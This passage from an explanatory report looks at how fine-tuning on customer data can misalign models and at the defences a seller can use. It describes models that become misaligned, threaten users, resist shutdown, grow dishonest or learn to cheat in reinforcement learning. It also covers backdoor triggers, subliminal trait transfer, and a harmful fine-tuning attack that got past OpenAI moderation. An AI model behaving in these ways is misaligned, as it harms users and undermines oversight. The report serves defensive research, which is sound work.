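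A seller could build the penalty into its procedure. The hospital would then get a model that is harmful only on medical questions, but those are the questions the hospital needs it to answer.

Researchers disagree about what the broad solution is. Soligo and colleagues found that models trained on different bad datasets share one internal direction for misalignment. Li and colleagues found the same for datasets in similar formats, with a similarity of 0.77 between bad medical and bad financial advice, where 1 means identical directions. Between medical advice and insecure code it was −0.04, or no similarity. When Li and colleagues removed the insecure-code direction from the medical model, it became more misaligned. They also reject the idea that the model takes on an evil persona. However, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that blocking a small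 set of persona-related directions throughout training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions had almost no effect.

Parts of the effect are predictable, so a seller may not need to wait for the theory. Li and colleagues measured how close each test question was to the training data inside the original model, before any fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, answers tended to be more harmful on questions closer to the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's internal state before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores afterwards. Both kinds of prediction require access to M, which a seller has but an API customer does not.

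The spread of misalignment seems to depend more on the task than on the subject. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) paired each of three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with each of four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). Misalignment spread more readily to the same task in another subject than to another task in the same subject. If the hospital trains on advice, its safety test should therefore include requests for advice about money and other matters far from medicine.

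The procedure's settings also affect how far a trained behaviour spreads. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found that gentler or shorter training reduces this spread mainly because the model learns less of the behaviour. For unsafe behaviour, training only the later layers worked better. The model still learned the behaviour strongly within the subject it was trained on, and it was less misaligned outside that subject.

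### Facts that are harmless one at a time

An expert could find something wrong with the examples in all these files, but not with those in the work on "weird generalization" by Betley and others. Schneier (2026) reproduces their summary in *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations*. In one of their experiments, a model trained to give outdated names for birds behaved as though it were living in the 19th century and cited the telegraph as a major recent invention.

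In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model on 90 facts that match Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. No single fact is harmful or identifies him, but the model adopted a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned.

A screen that judges examples one by one cannot reject such a file without rejecting at least one of the 90 facts, and it would then also reject innocent files that mention Wagner. The harm comes from the facts taken together. A reader who saw all 90 might well recognise the man, but nobody would become suspicious from reading the bird names, even all at once.

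The bird experiment suggests a risk for the hospital, though only by analogy. If many of the hospital's notes are 20 years old and use drug names from that time, the assistant might answer as if it were 20 years ago, even about treatments that aren't in the notes. The hospital could easily check this by asking the trained model about recent changes in guidelines.

Until recently, researchers knew of only a few dozen datasets with such side effects. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) produced 6,575, each with about 150 examples. Many look as natural as real training data but make a model more likely to, for instance, threaten the user or resist being shut down. The researchers asked 21 machine learning specialists to read some of the datasets and choose each one's side effect from a list of eight. The specialists were right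 63% of the time. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, because many datasets had several of the listed effects.

GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86% of the time on the same datasets, partly because it often answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets caused. A seller that has staff read customers' files therefore gets little protection against this kind of problem, and would probably do better to have a model read them.

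Training data has also had unexpected effects outside the laboratory. Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a dataset for teaching business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. Anthropic discovered this only after release, even though it had written the data itself, knew the model and had good reason to look for such effects.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025, even the whole collection contains nothing that a reader could connect with the effect. The experiment has four steps:

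1. Give a "teacher" model a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls.
2. Have it write something unrelated, such as sequences of numbers, and remove anything that hints at the trait.
3. Fine-tune a "student" model on what is left.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student names owls more often than before. Askin and colleagues describe the more worrying version, in which a misaligned teacher passes on its misalignment through numbers, code or worked reasoning.

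*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that the effect is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model. A short calculation shows why that should help. Let both start from weights θ₀, let the teacher's weights be θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is small, and let J be the matrix of rates at which the model's outputs change as its weights change. On any given input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one small training step of size η to copy the teacher's output (using squared error), its weights move by

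d = η JᵀJΔ, so Δ · d = η ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's weights, whatever the input is about. Copying the teacher on number sequences can make the student more like the teacher in other ways, including in its preference for owls. If the student starts from other weights, its J is different and the inequality no longer follows. The calculation covers only one small step and does not guarantee that the student picks up any particular trait.

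A direct comparison in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) fits this account. A Qwen model instructed to love cats wrote a million number sequences, and the researchers fine-tuned two models on them with the same settings. The student built on the same Qwen model named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the setting. The Llama student did so in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000 before training. Each setting had only one run, but smaller repeats showed the same gap.

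The hospital might meet this problem if it used a model to turn its notes into example pairs, as Microsoft's tool does, and then trained a model from the same family on those pairs. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) observes that the effect appears reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models when researchers fine-tune them through OpenAI's API. The paper attributes the effect to low-rank training (LoRA). If so, the seller's choice of method would be part of the problem. This explanation could not be tested on OpenAI's models because OpenAI does not publish the details of its method.

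The risk remains even when the student writes its own examples. In one of Askin and colleagues' experiments, the student wrote all the text and the misaligned teacher only supplied the probability of each piece of it. The student still became misaligned, and more so than through ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's text. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows a trait passing to a student only through the scores an AI judge gives its answers. Customers who use an AI grader would need to know whether the grader is aligned, which they cannot determine by reading its scores.

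Testing the student only for the teacher's known trait is also not enough. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that related traits can increase too, and that such a test can miss them.

### How far the experiments reach

Nearly all these datasets are artificial. Models wrote most of them, often under instructions to be wrong. The main test on natural human errors found almost no effect. Betley and colleagues told the referees that emergent misalignment is unlikely when practitioners curate their data carefully. The side effects that Ye and colleagues found are often small, and some did not recur when they repeated the training.

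The models are also small or old by the standards of December 2026. Ye and colleagues used a model with 1.7 billion weights to search for their datasets and checked them on models with up to 14 billion, while OpenAI's experiments used GPT-4o and o3-mini. Newer models are not necessarily safer. GPT-4.1 did worse than GPT-4o, and larger models gave more misaligned answers in most of the model families that later researchers tried.

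Other models did most of the grading. Li and colleagues scored 200 answers by hand, and their scores had a correlation of only 0.60 with those of their AI judge. Random judging errors would tend to hide a pattern like theirs rather than create one, but they make any exact percentage doubtful. Some studies also measure a model's behavior only after fine-tuning, so they don't separate what the data changed from what was already there. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) addresses this by pairing each bad dataset with a matching harmless one and measuring the change from the original model. A seller could use the same design for its own tests.

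### A certificate for a dataset has to name the model

A seller might hope to check a customer's file once, certify it as safe, and let the customer use it with any model on the menu. That fails if there is a file D and two base models for which

g(A(M₁, D)) ≤ 0 < g(A(M₂, D)).

The cat experiment comes close to such a case, though the preference involved was harmless. In an example with real harm, training on school maths problems weakened refusals in OLMo-2-13B but not in most of the other models that Cao and colleagues tried. Betley and colleagues cite experiments in which training on bad legal advice led to misaligned answers 40% of the time in GPT-4.1 and 5% of the time in Qwen3-32B. If the limit were 10%, the same file would pass for Qwen3-32B but fail for GPT-4.1.

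Ye and colleagues provide the best evidence against this conclusion. They searched for side effects in one small Qwen model, but 72% of their datasets produced the same side effect in all five other models they tried. They conclude that the effects are largely properties of the data, which makes it reasonable to try to predict them from the data alone. If they are right, a warning about a dataset may well apply to other models too.

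A clean result on one model carries over less reliably to other models. Even in that collection, 28% of the datasets failed to produce the effect in at least one of the five models, so a seller that tested only on that model would have approved a file that does harm in others. The figure was 47% for the datasets whose effects were hardest to predict, where a certificate would be most useful because nobody would catch the problem by reading the examples.

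The certificate therefore has to list the exact version of M, the procedure and the tests. It should also list any model that wrote or graded the examples.

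## Screening, protected training and tests after training

A seller that trains models on customers' files can take steps to protect the resulting models before, during and after training. Few of these steps come with a proof, and most are supported by experiments on a handful of models and datasets, so the seller can promise less than it might first seem.

### Screening the file

A screen is usually a classifier, a model that reads one training example at a time and scores it for several kinds of harm. The seller sets a threshold and removes the examples above it or, like Microsoft, rejects the file if there are too many. Openly harmful material is the easiest to catch, and catching it is important. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to sort news articles by topic. After training on harmless data, the model complied with 8% of the harmful requests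 in HarmBench, a public test set. When 5% of the training examples were harmful requests with harmful answers, it complied with 93%.

A stricter threshold catches more harmful examples but also removes more harmless ones. If a screen wrongly flagged 1% of the hospital's 20,000 notes, the hospital would lose 200. Most would probably be about overdoses, self-harm or sexual health, since those notes look most like harmful content. The assistant would then learn least about patients who need especially careful advice.

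Moving the threshold leaves some problems unsolved. *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Fine-tuning APIs* (Davies et al., 2025) demonstrated a limit on checks of single examples, and *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., October 2026) showed that data can pass a screen and still misalign a model.

After screening, a seller can truthfully promise that a named classifier found nothing above a stated threshold. That promise doesn't cover wrong doses or harmless files that weaken refusals. Some customers cannot accept screening. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026) points out that privacy rules or contracts may prevent a full inspection. Patient notes are an obvious example.

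### Hardening the model before the file arrives

Akram and colleagues therefore work on the model before any customer is involved. This is the only kind of protected training that a seller can finish without the customer's data, so it comes closest to selling safety separately from the data. Their method, VaccineBooster, combines two earlier methods.

The first, Vaccine, deals with the internal numbers *h* that one layer of the model passes to the next. Harmful fine-tuning shifts these numbers. During safety training, Vaccine finds the small shift that would do most damage to the model's refusals, applies it, and trains the model to refuse anyway:

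h′ = h + ρ · g / ‖g‖,

where g is the gradient of the refusal error with respect to h, and ρ sets the size of the shift.

The second, Booster, simulates a customer who trains on harmful examples. Let g_h be the gradient of the model's error on harmful answers. One simulated training step moves the weights from θ to θ′ = θ − ε · g_h / ‖g_h‖, and Booster calculates the harmful gradient again at θ′, giving g_h′. VaccineBooster then updates the original weights against

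g_s + λ · (g_h − g_h′),

where g_s is the gradient for refusals under Vaccine's shift. The second term reduces how much a harmful step would improve the model's harmful answers, so training should end up somewhere that harmful fine-tuning makes slow progress.

The evidence that it works is weak. The researchers safety-trained Llama-2-7B in this way and then fine-tuned it on 500 harmful examples. The model refused all ten test requests before the fine-tuning but only two afterwards, or four in a second run with identical settings. With Booster alone, it still refused five after fine-tuning. VaccineBooster did get the best score from OpenAI's content filter, 0.315 compared with 0.401 for Booster and 0.411 for Vaccine (lower is safer). But the experiment had no unprotected model for comparison, so it doesn't show how much any of the three helped. It also didn't include an ordinary task, which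 would have been needed to test whether hardening makes a model harder to train for legitimate purposes.

Akram and colleagues say most of this themselves, and a file of only harmful examples is a harsher test than most sellers would face. Still, a seller could promise only that it had carried out the hardening, not what the hardening would achieve.

### Mixing in safety examples

An older and simpler method is to add safety examples to the customer's file. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned LLaMA and Falcon models that had no safety training on 20,000 everyday instructions from Alpaca. Without safety examples, LLaMA-7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. The researchers then added between 100 and 2,000 harmful instructions to the training data, each paired with a safe response from GPT-3.5 Turbo, usually a refusal.

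Adding 500 to 1,000 of these, or about 3% to 5% of the file, made the models much safer, and their scores on three standard benchmarks stayed within a point. With 2,000, LLaMA-7B was needlessly cautious about more than half of 50 harmless questions that sounded dangerous. Refusing to explain how to kill weeds is an example of such caution.

Safety examples phrased as questions, such as "How do I break into a house?", gave less protection against requests phrased as instructions, such as "Write a guide to breaking into a house."

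In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) tested Bianchi and colleagues' method on files with added harmful data, which the original experiments did not have. They trained Llama-2-7B on files of maths problems, film reviews and code, each with 10% harmful examples. The model complied with 77% to 87% of harmful requests without protection, and with 6% to 7% when safety examples were mixed in. A seller can keep its own stock of safety examples and add them to any file without reading it, but still has to guess which harms the customer's users will ask about.

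### Treating safety as an earlier lesson

Continual learning is the study of how to teach a model a new task without making it forget an old one. Alssum and colleagues treated refusing harmful requests as the old task and the customer's task as the new one. They compared six existing methods, and dark experience replay (DER) performed best overall.

Before fine-tuning, the seller stores a few hundred harmful requests x. With each it stores z, the scores that the safety-trained model gives to every possible next piece of text. Training then minimises

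L_task(θ) + λ · mean ‖f_θ(x) − z‖²,

where L_task is the error on the customer's data and f_θ(x) stands for the new model's scores on the stored requests. The scores carry more information than the text of a refusal, because they also record how close the model came to writing something else.

In the main experiment, the researchers stored 250 requests and trained on 5,000 examples. When the examples were harmless maths problems, DER cut compliance with harmful requests from 66% to 0.5%. When 30% of the examples were harmful, it cut compliance from 85% to 5%. The 66% compliance without DER is high compared with that of the newer models Cao and colleagues tested, perhaps because Alssum and colleagues had done the safety training themselves. After training with 10% harmful data, the model with DER also wrongly refused 14% of harmless questions that sounded dangerous, compared with 1% for the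 unprotected model.

Another method, learning without forgetting, stores no safety data. It keeps the new model's internal numbers close to the old model's on the customer's own examples. With 10% harmful data, it looked like the better choice, with 3% compliance with harmful requests and 3% needless refusals. With 20% harmful data, compliance rose to 56%, which a seller that had tested the method only up to 10% would have had no reason to expect.

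A third method, A-GEM, comes with something like a proof. Whenever a training step for the customer's task would raise the error on stored safety examples, A-GEM removes the part responsible:

g ← g − (g · g_safe / ‖g_safe‖²) · g_safe.

The new g is at right angles to g_safe, so a very small step in that direction leaves the error on the stored examples unchanged. But real training takes thousands of finite steps, and a few hundred stored examples cannot represent every harmful request. On maths problems, A-GEM held compliance to about 1% when the data was harmless, but compliance reached 17% when 10% of the training examples were harmful.

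### Holding a few words in place

DER copies the old model's scores for the whole vocabulary. PACT, the method that Wang and colleagues propose in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, constrains only about 50 tokens, the words and word fragments in which a model writes. To find them, the researchers compare a safety-trained model with the version from before its safety training. Both read the same harmful requests and the same safe responses, and each token v gets the score

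d(v) = mean [p_safe(v | x, y_<t) − p_before(v | x, y_<t)],

where y_<t is the response up to position t. The highest-scoring tokens include "I", "'m", "cannot" and "but", which are the pieces of a typical refusal.

Making these tokens more likely in a model without safety training reduced its compliance with harmful requests from 33.5% to 0.5%. Doing the same for random tokens had almost no effect.

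During fine-tuning, PACT adds a KL penalty that keeps the new model's probabilities for these tokens close to those of the original safety-trained model, with more weight on tokens with higher scores. The probabilities of other tokens can change freely. The original model is a poor reference when a training example is harmful, because it reads a harmful request followed by the start of a harmful answer, which makes it less likely to refuse. PACT therefore mixes in the probabilities that the original model gives when it sees the answer so far but not the request. In one experiment, this change alone cut compliance from 51.5% to 10.5%.

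When 10% of the training data was harmful, PACT reduced Qwen2.5-7B's compliance on HarmBench from about 95% to 29.5% after training on maths, 20.5% after film reviews and 13.5% after news articles. The original model complied with 7%, so the protection was incomplete. PACT did better on Llama-3.1-8B, where it cut compliance after maths training from 87% to zero.

### Repairing the model afterwards

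A seller can also let training weaken a model's refusals and repair them afterwards. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) found that a single safety example can be enough. They searched 256 candidates for the one that would best restore the original model's refusals without changing its behaviour on the customer's task, then trained the damaged model on it ten times. In the example they chose, a user asks how to bypass system security checks and the assistant declines.

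Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised compliance above 95% in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The repair lowered it to 0%, 16% and 10% respectively, slightly below each model's level before fine-tuning. It worked equally well after fine-tuning on 1,000 harmful examples. For GPT-4.1, the researchers used ten safety examples, the minimum OpenAI's API accepts, and tested the repair only after harmless training on database queries. It lowered compliance from 12% to zero.

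How well a single example works depends on which one is chosen. In Llama-2-7B, three general refusals each reduced compliance to 0.3% or less, while a refusal about malware left it at 16%. The researchers compared gradients to explain why the general refusals worked. One such refusal changes the weights mostly in the same few directions as the average change from all 256 examples, so the other 255 add little.

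They also prove a theorem. If the error has only r directions of sharp curvature and gets steeper the further the model is from the optimum, the number of training steps needed to bring the error within ε of its minimum is at most proportional to

r · (ℓ/μ) · log((L₀ − L*) / ε),

where ℓ measures the sharpest curvature, μ the steepness, L₀ the starting error and L* the minimum. The number of weights does not appear, which fits the finding that large models recover as quickly as small ones. But L is the error on the safety example used for the repair. The theorem therefore shows that the model will quickly learn that one refusal, and leaves it to the experiments to show that the model will refuse anything else.

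Ten training passes over a single refusal could also make a model refuse too much. Zhang and colleagues measured usefulness with task scores and two general benchmarks, which would probably not detect this.

### The same protection on different data

| Method | Harmful training data tested | Base models | Loss of usefulness | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaccineBooster | 100% | Llama-2-7B | Not measured | None |
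| Safety examples | None at first, later 10% | LLaMA-7B and 13B, Falcon-7B, later Llama-2-7B | Up to 1 point, plus needless refusals | None |
| DER | 0–30% | Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2B | Up to 2.8 points, plus needless refusals | None |
| PACT | 0–10% | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-2-9B | Up to 3.1 points | None |
| One-example repair | Up to 1,000 examples, alone or mixed with a task | Llama-2 and 3.1, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4.1 | Up to 0.3 points | Speed of repair only |

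The usefulness figures compare each method with unprotected fine-tuning on the same data. The methods are harder to compare with one another because the researchers used different harmful examples, test requests and judges.

One method's results on several files are a better guide to what a seller can expect. Two of the teams tested Safe LoRA, an earlier method that restricts how fine-tuning may change the weights. With 10% harmful data, Alssum and colleagues measured 24% compliance after training Llama-2-7B on maths and 72% after film reviews. Wang and colleagues measured 44.5% and 95% for the same two subjects in Qwen2.5-7B. The procedure, the base model and the share of harmful data were the same within each pair, so a seller that quoted its maths result to a customer with film reviews would have greatly understated the compliance to expect.

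Changing the base model can matter as much. Another method in the same comparison, AsFT, kept compliance to 7% in Llama-3.2-1B but let it reach 95% in Llama-3.1-8B, with maths as the task both times. PACT and DER have been steadier so far, though each has been tested on only three or four models. A seller can honestly present such results as a track record, listing the models, tasks and shares of harmful data behind them, but has no grounds for promising the same results at a share nobody has tested.

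All five methods protect refusals, but none would stop the hospital's assistant from learning a doubled dose, because they treat any dosing information in the notes as the task the customer wants the model to learn.

### Testing the finished model

OpenAI and Microsoft run much the same tests on every customer's tuned model before releasing it. This keeps testing cheap and consistent, but it also means a model can behave well on the test questions and badly elsewhere.

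In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tried a test that adapts to the customer's data. They gave an AI agent, Claude Sonnet 4, access to the training file, the original model and the tuned one. The agent could read examples, have other models summarise the whole file, question both models, and write new tests based on what it found in the data. It then gave the training job a risk score from 0 to 10. The researchers ran the agent 20 times on each of 13 tuned models, eight from attacks that basic content screening does not catch and five from ordinary data.

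With the threshold set to allow false alarms in 1% of audits of ordinary models, the agent detected 56% of the attacks, including at least one of every kind. A standard set of 330 harmful requests alone detected 19%, and reading the training data alone detected 23%. The combination works better because the agent can use the data to decide what to ask the model.

The false-alarm rate is uncertain because it is based on only 100 audits of ordinary models, covering five datasets, so 1% means a single audit. With a slightly different set of tools, the agent detected 4% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1% and nearly 60% at 5%, so a few audits can change the result substantially. Having a lead agent review the reports of ten others seems promising. With access only to the data and the models, this arrangement detected 49% of attacks with no false alarms, compared with 6% for a single agent.

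Even if the figures hold, most alarms would be false. Suppose a seller runs 100,000 training jobs and 100 of them are attacks. The agent would catch about 56 attacks and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one flagged job in 19 would be an attack. The seller would need people to investigate flagged jobs rather than simply cancel them, and the hospital might wait days for a model that has nothing wrong with it.

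Some of the "false" alarms were reasonable, though. The agent often gave high scores to harmless fine-tuning jobs, including one on Alpaca, a dataset known to weaken refusals. A seller that cares about the model's behaviour rather than the customer's motives would want to know about such weakening.

### Models that pass the standard test

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (April 2026) tested three of the seemingly easy remedies for emergent misalignment. They found that all three could make a model look well behaved on the standard questions while it still misbehaved in contexts that resembled its training data.

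The first remedy is to dilute the bad data. The researchers mixed the insecure code from the original experiment with harmless conversations and trained GPT-4o on the mixture. On the standard questions, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4%, even when 90% of the examples were insecure code. But when the researchers added an instruction to write the answer as Python text, a model trained on 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22% of the time. Some misalignment appeared even with 5% insecure code. GPT-4.1, trained on the same 20% mixture, gave misaligned answers 31% of the time.

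The effect was weaker when the bad and good data looked alike. GPT-4o was trained on a set of recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest normal. It gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 9% of its answers were misaligned when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip.

The second remedy is to train on good data afterwards. After 10,000 harmless conversations, the model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 0.1% of the time on the standard questions and 0.4% with the coding instruction. That is a large improvement, and many customers would accept the remaining rate. However, Dubiński and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on a model that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. Safety training on chats removed the misalignment from chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the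 model carried out tasks with tools.

The third remedy, inoculation prompting, changes the instructions in the training data. If the hospital's notes contain sound advice but are rude about patients, the seller can add "You are rude about patients" to every training example and leave that instruction out when doctors use the assistant. Because the instruction accounts for the rudeness, the model is less likely to become rude in general. For the same reason, training on insecure code did little harm when the user had asked for it for a class.

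In the experiments, inoculation largely worked when the test had no special instruction. But models inoculated with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" while training on insecure code gave misaligned answers when told to be truthful. Neither the original model nor one trained on secure code did so. The researchers also inoculated models against the Hitler persona with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without inoculation, models asked their name in the format of the training data said Hitler 31% of the time. Most of the inoculated models almost never did, but they said it nearly every time when the test included the inoculation instruction. Some also said it when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

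Even the class version of the insecure code was less harmless than it had seemed. When the questions also mentioned a class and a legitimate purpose, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, though GPT-4o's behavior hardly changed.

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model can fit bad examples by changing how it behaves in general or how it behaves when a prompt contains certain cues. The remedies mostly remove the general change. A standard test contains few of the cues, so it mostly measures general behaviour. A customer's own requests may contain many, because people usually train a model on the kind of material they will use it for. The GPT-4o figures for 20% insecure code imply that about 11% of answers would be misaligned if half the requests contained the cue. This is a rough estimate, because the researchers put general questions into a coding format and did not measure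 ordinary coding work.

Clustered errors in the notes are a risk for the hospital. If most of the wrong doses came from the children's ward, the assistant could do well on general medical questions and badly on anything that looked like a note about a child. The seller should therefore write some test questions in the format of the hospital's notes and cover every ward. To choose suitable questions, the seller or an auditing agent working for it must be able to read the hospital's file.

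These experiments used small supervised runs, and some changes to the training reduced misalignment. When GPT-4.1 trained on its own answers instead of another model's, misalignment under the exact inoculation instruction fell from 22% to 12%. Including written reasoning in the training data cut misalignment under that instruction from 18% to 3% in DeepSeek-V3.1. Anthropic's training has both features, which may partly explain why it reported that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%. Anthropic has started using inoculation to train Claude.

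### Inoculating only some of the data

In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues respond with a more selective version of inoculation. They argue that ordinary inoculation fails because every example carries the same instruction, so nothing in the data shows the model how to behave without it. The model may then misbehave under similar instructions. Without the instruction, it may also lose some of the behavior the customer wanted, because it learned that behavior only with the instruction present.

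Their stratified inoculation prompting has three steps:

1. Use a classifier to find examples that almost certainly lack the bad trait.
2. Give those examples a variety of other instructions, including some that forbid the trait, and give the inoculation instruction to all the rest.
3. Repeat the safe examples until they fill a quarter of the training data.

The aim of one test was to teach a model French from answers written entirely in capitals, without teaching it to write in capitals. Of the 5,000 training examples, 3,750 were French answers in capitals, and the other 1,250 were copies of 250 normal French answers.

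In five such tests, models showed the bad trait under unrelated or merely similar instructions about as rarely as models trained only on safe examples did. The method also preserved more of the trait the researchers wanted. In the two tests with harmful advice, it left clearly less emergent misalignment than ordinary inoculation did. Misalignment was close to its level before fine-tuning in the test with dangerous advice about extreme sports, but more of it remained in the test with risky financial advice.

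Putting bad examples in the safe group during the first step quickly brought the trait back, while putting a safe example in the inoculated group did little harm. A seller should therefore inoculate any example it is unsure about.

The exact inoculation instruction still triggers the bad trait. Adding that instruction to some safe examples makes the trigger less reliable. Training can also tie the trait to a rare password, which a seller could block when people use the model. Both measures help only if the seller controls the customer's access to the model, as it does with an API but not with a toolkit.

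A seller that used this method could promise less leakage of a trait it had identified beforehand. The experiments covered only supervised fine-tuning, and the researchers had built every dataset in matched pairs, so they knew which examples were safe. A classifier could probably pick out the hospital's polite notes, but the seller would need the pharmacists again to pick out the notes with the right doses.

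## Poisoned data and promises about how much of it is tolerable

A seller might promise that, with its procedure, a limited number of poisoned examples in the customer's file will barely change the finished model. Some of these promises come with proofs. The value of such a promise depends on how the poisoned examples got into the file.

### Careless, contaminated or malicious

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, separate three cases, which would look like this at the hospital:

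- **Careless collection.** Nobody means any harm, but a clerk types 50 mg instead of 5 mg, or nearly all the notes come from one ward.
- **Contamination by an outsider.** Somebody plants examples to change the model, such as a contractor who turns the notes into example pairs.
- **A malicious customer.** The customer writes the bad examples itself because it wants a model that the seller would refuse to supply.

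Let D be the file the seller receives, and D* the file as it would have been without the poison. A robustness promise is a guarantee that if D and D* differ in at most *k* records, A(M, D) will behave much like A(M, D*). It compares two models without using g, the customer's measure of harm.

The promise gives no protection against a malicious customer. The file is exactly what the customer intended, so D* is the same as D, and a model that learned everything in the file would satisfy the promise. Bowen and colleagues tested this case on OpenAI's fine-tuning service. After they slightly modified their harmful examples, the moderation system let through a version of GPT-4o that answered nearly any harmful request. A seller dealing with a malicious customer has to rely on screening, testing and the right to withhold the model.

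In the other two cases D* does exist, but the model trained on it may be unsafe. Training on Alpaca, the set of everyday instructions, weakened refusals in many models even though nobody had poisoned it. A seller could correctly certify that 20 poisoned records made no difference to a model, even if that model complies with 40% of harmful requests.

The seller could instead test A(M, D) directly, with questions that do not come from the customer's file. Robustness matters most for behaviour that this test is likely to miss, such as a backdoor, which appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger.

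Careless collection can also make it hard to say what D* is. In an example from Bowen and colleagues, a company wants a politically balanced model for editing news, but its training articles lean one way on some issues. Every article could be true, because the problem is the proportions. Many different collections would have been balanced, so there is no definite number of bad records to compare with *k*.

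### A limit that applies to every learner

In 1993 Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved that no learning method can tolerate more than a certain share of malicious examples. In their model, a learner sorts cases into "yes" and "no" and has to get less than a share ε of each kind wrong. Each example it receives has a probability β of coming from an adversary, who knows the method and can supply anything. The learner cannot reliably succeed if

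β ≥ ε / (1 + ε).

For an error of 5%, the limit is 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%.

The proof describes two situations that have different correct answers but produce identical data. Suppose the learner has to say which drugs are safe for patients with kidney disease. Drug V is safe and drug X is not. The learner has to work out whether U is safe and W is not, or W is safe and U is not.

In the world where U is safe, 95% of the genuine "safe" examples are about V and 5% are about U. Of the genuine "unsafe" examples, 95% are about X and 5% are about W. The adversary replaces 4.8% of the "safe" examples with false ones about W, and 4.8% of the "unsafe" examples with false ones about U. The genuine examples about U now make up 95.2% of 5%, or 4.8%, of the "safe" group. U and W therefore appear equally often within each group.

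In the world where W is the safe drug, an adversary who does the reverse produces the same mixture. The learner cannot tell the two worlds apart, so any answer it gives about U and W will be wrong in one of the worlds for at least 5% of the safe or the unsafe cases. The general formula comes from setting the number of false examples equal to the number of surviving genuine ones, β = (1 − β)ε, and solving for β.

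More data or computing power would not help, since the mixture stays the same however many examples the learner sees. Kearns and Li also show that a learner can tolerate malicious error rates below ε/4 for the tasks they study, given enough examples and unlimited computing time. For a target error ε of 5%, a malicious rate of 1.2% is tolerable in principle and a rate of 4.8% is not. Random mistakes are much easier to handle, and for some tasks efficient methods tolerate randomly wrong labels at rates approaching one half.

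It can also matter whether the corrupted records are random, as typing errors roughly are, or chosen, as when a dishonest employee picks the notes that matter most. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares an adversary who corrupts a random subset of the data with one who chooses the subset. For efficient methods that have to work on any distribution of data, choosing the subset makes almost no difference. For methods designed for one known distribution, the paper constructs tasks in which choosing the subset lowers the tolerable rate of corruption by an arbitrarily large factor, under a standard assumption from cryptography.

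The hospital's limit was one dangerous answer in 1,000. If its task were of this yes-or-no kind, the formula would give a tolerable share of just under 0.1%, or about 20 malicious notes in 20,000. If more notes than that were malicious, no seller working from the file alone could promise to meet the limit.

The proof assumes that everything the learner knows comes from the tainted file. A few sound examples about U and W from the hospital's pharmacists would settle which drug is safe. A seller with separate, trustworthy test questions can therefore reject a bad model even if no training method could have avoided producing it from the file alone.

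### Certificates from a vote

A seller can sometimes prove that poisoned data did not change a particular answer. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) divide the training file into separate parts, train a model on each, and take a vote among the models. A fixed formula assigns each example to a part based only on that example's content, so adding one example never moves another. One added example can therefore affect only one model and change at most one vote.

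Suppose 100 models vote on whether a dose is safe, and the result is 70 to 30. Each vote that switches sides narrows the gap by two, so it takes 20 switches to reach a tie. In general, if the top two answers get n₁ and n₂ votes, the result can withstand

(n₁ − n₂) / 2

added or removed examples, rounded down. That is 20 here, or 19 if the rule for breaking ties favours the losing answer.

Changing an example counts as removing one and adding another, which may affect two shards. The certificate would therefore cover only about ten notes with altered doses. For false labels, Levine and Feizi avoid this by ignoring the label when they assign an example to a shard. The hospital could similarly assign each note using only the description of the patient.

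The seller can calculate the certificate from the file it has, without knowing which examples are bad, and the proof holds even if the attacker controls every shard the bad examples reach. But each model is trained on only a small part of the data, here 200 of the 20,000 notes. Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of their test images against more than 500 added examples on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and against nine on CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs.

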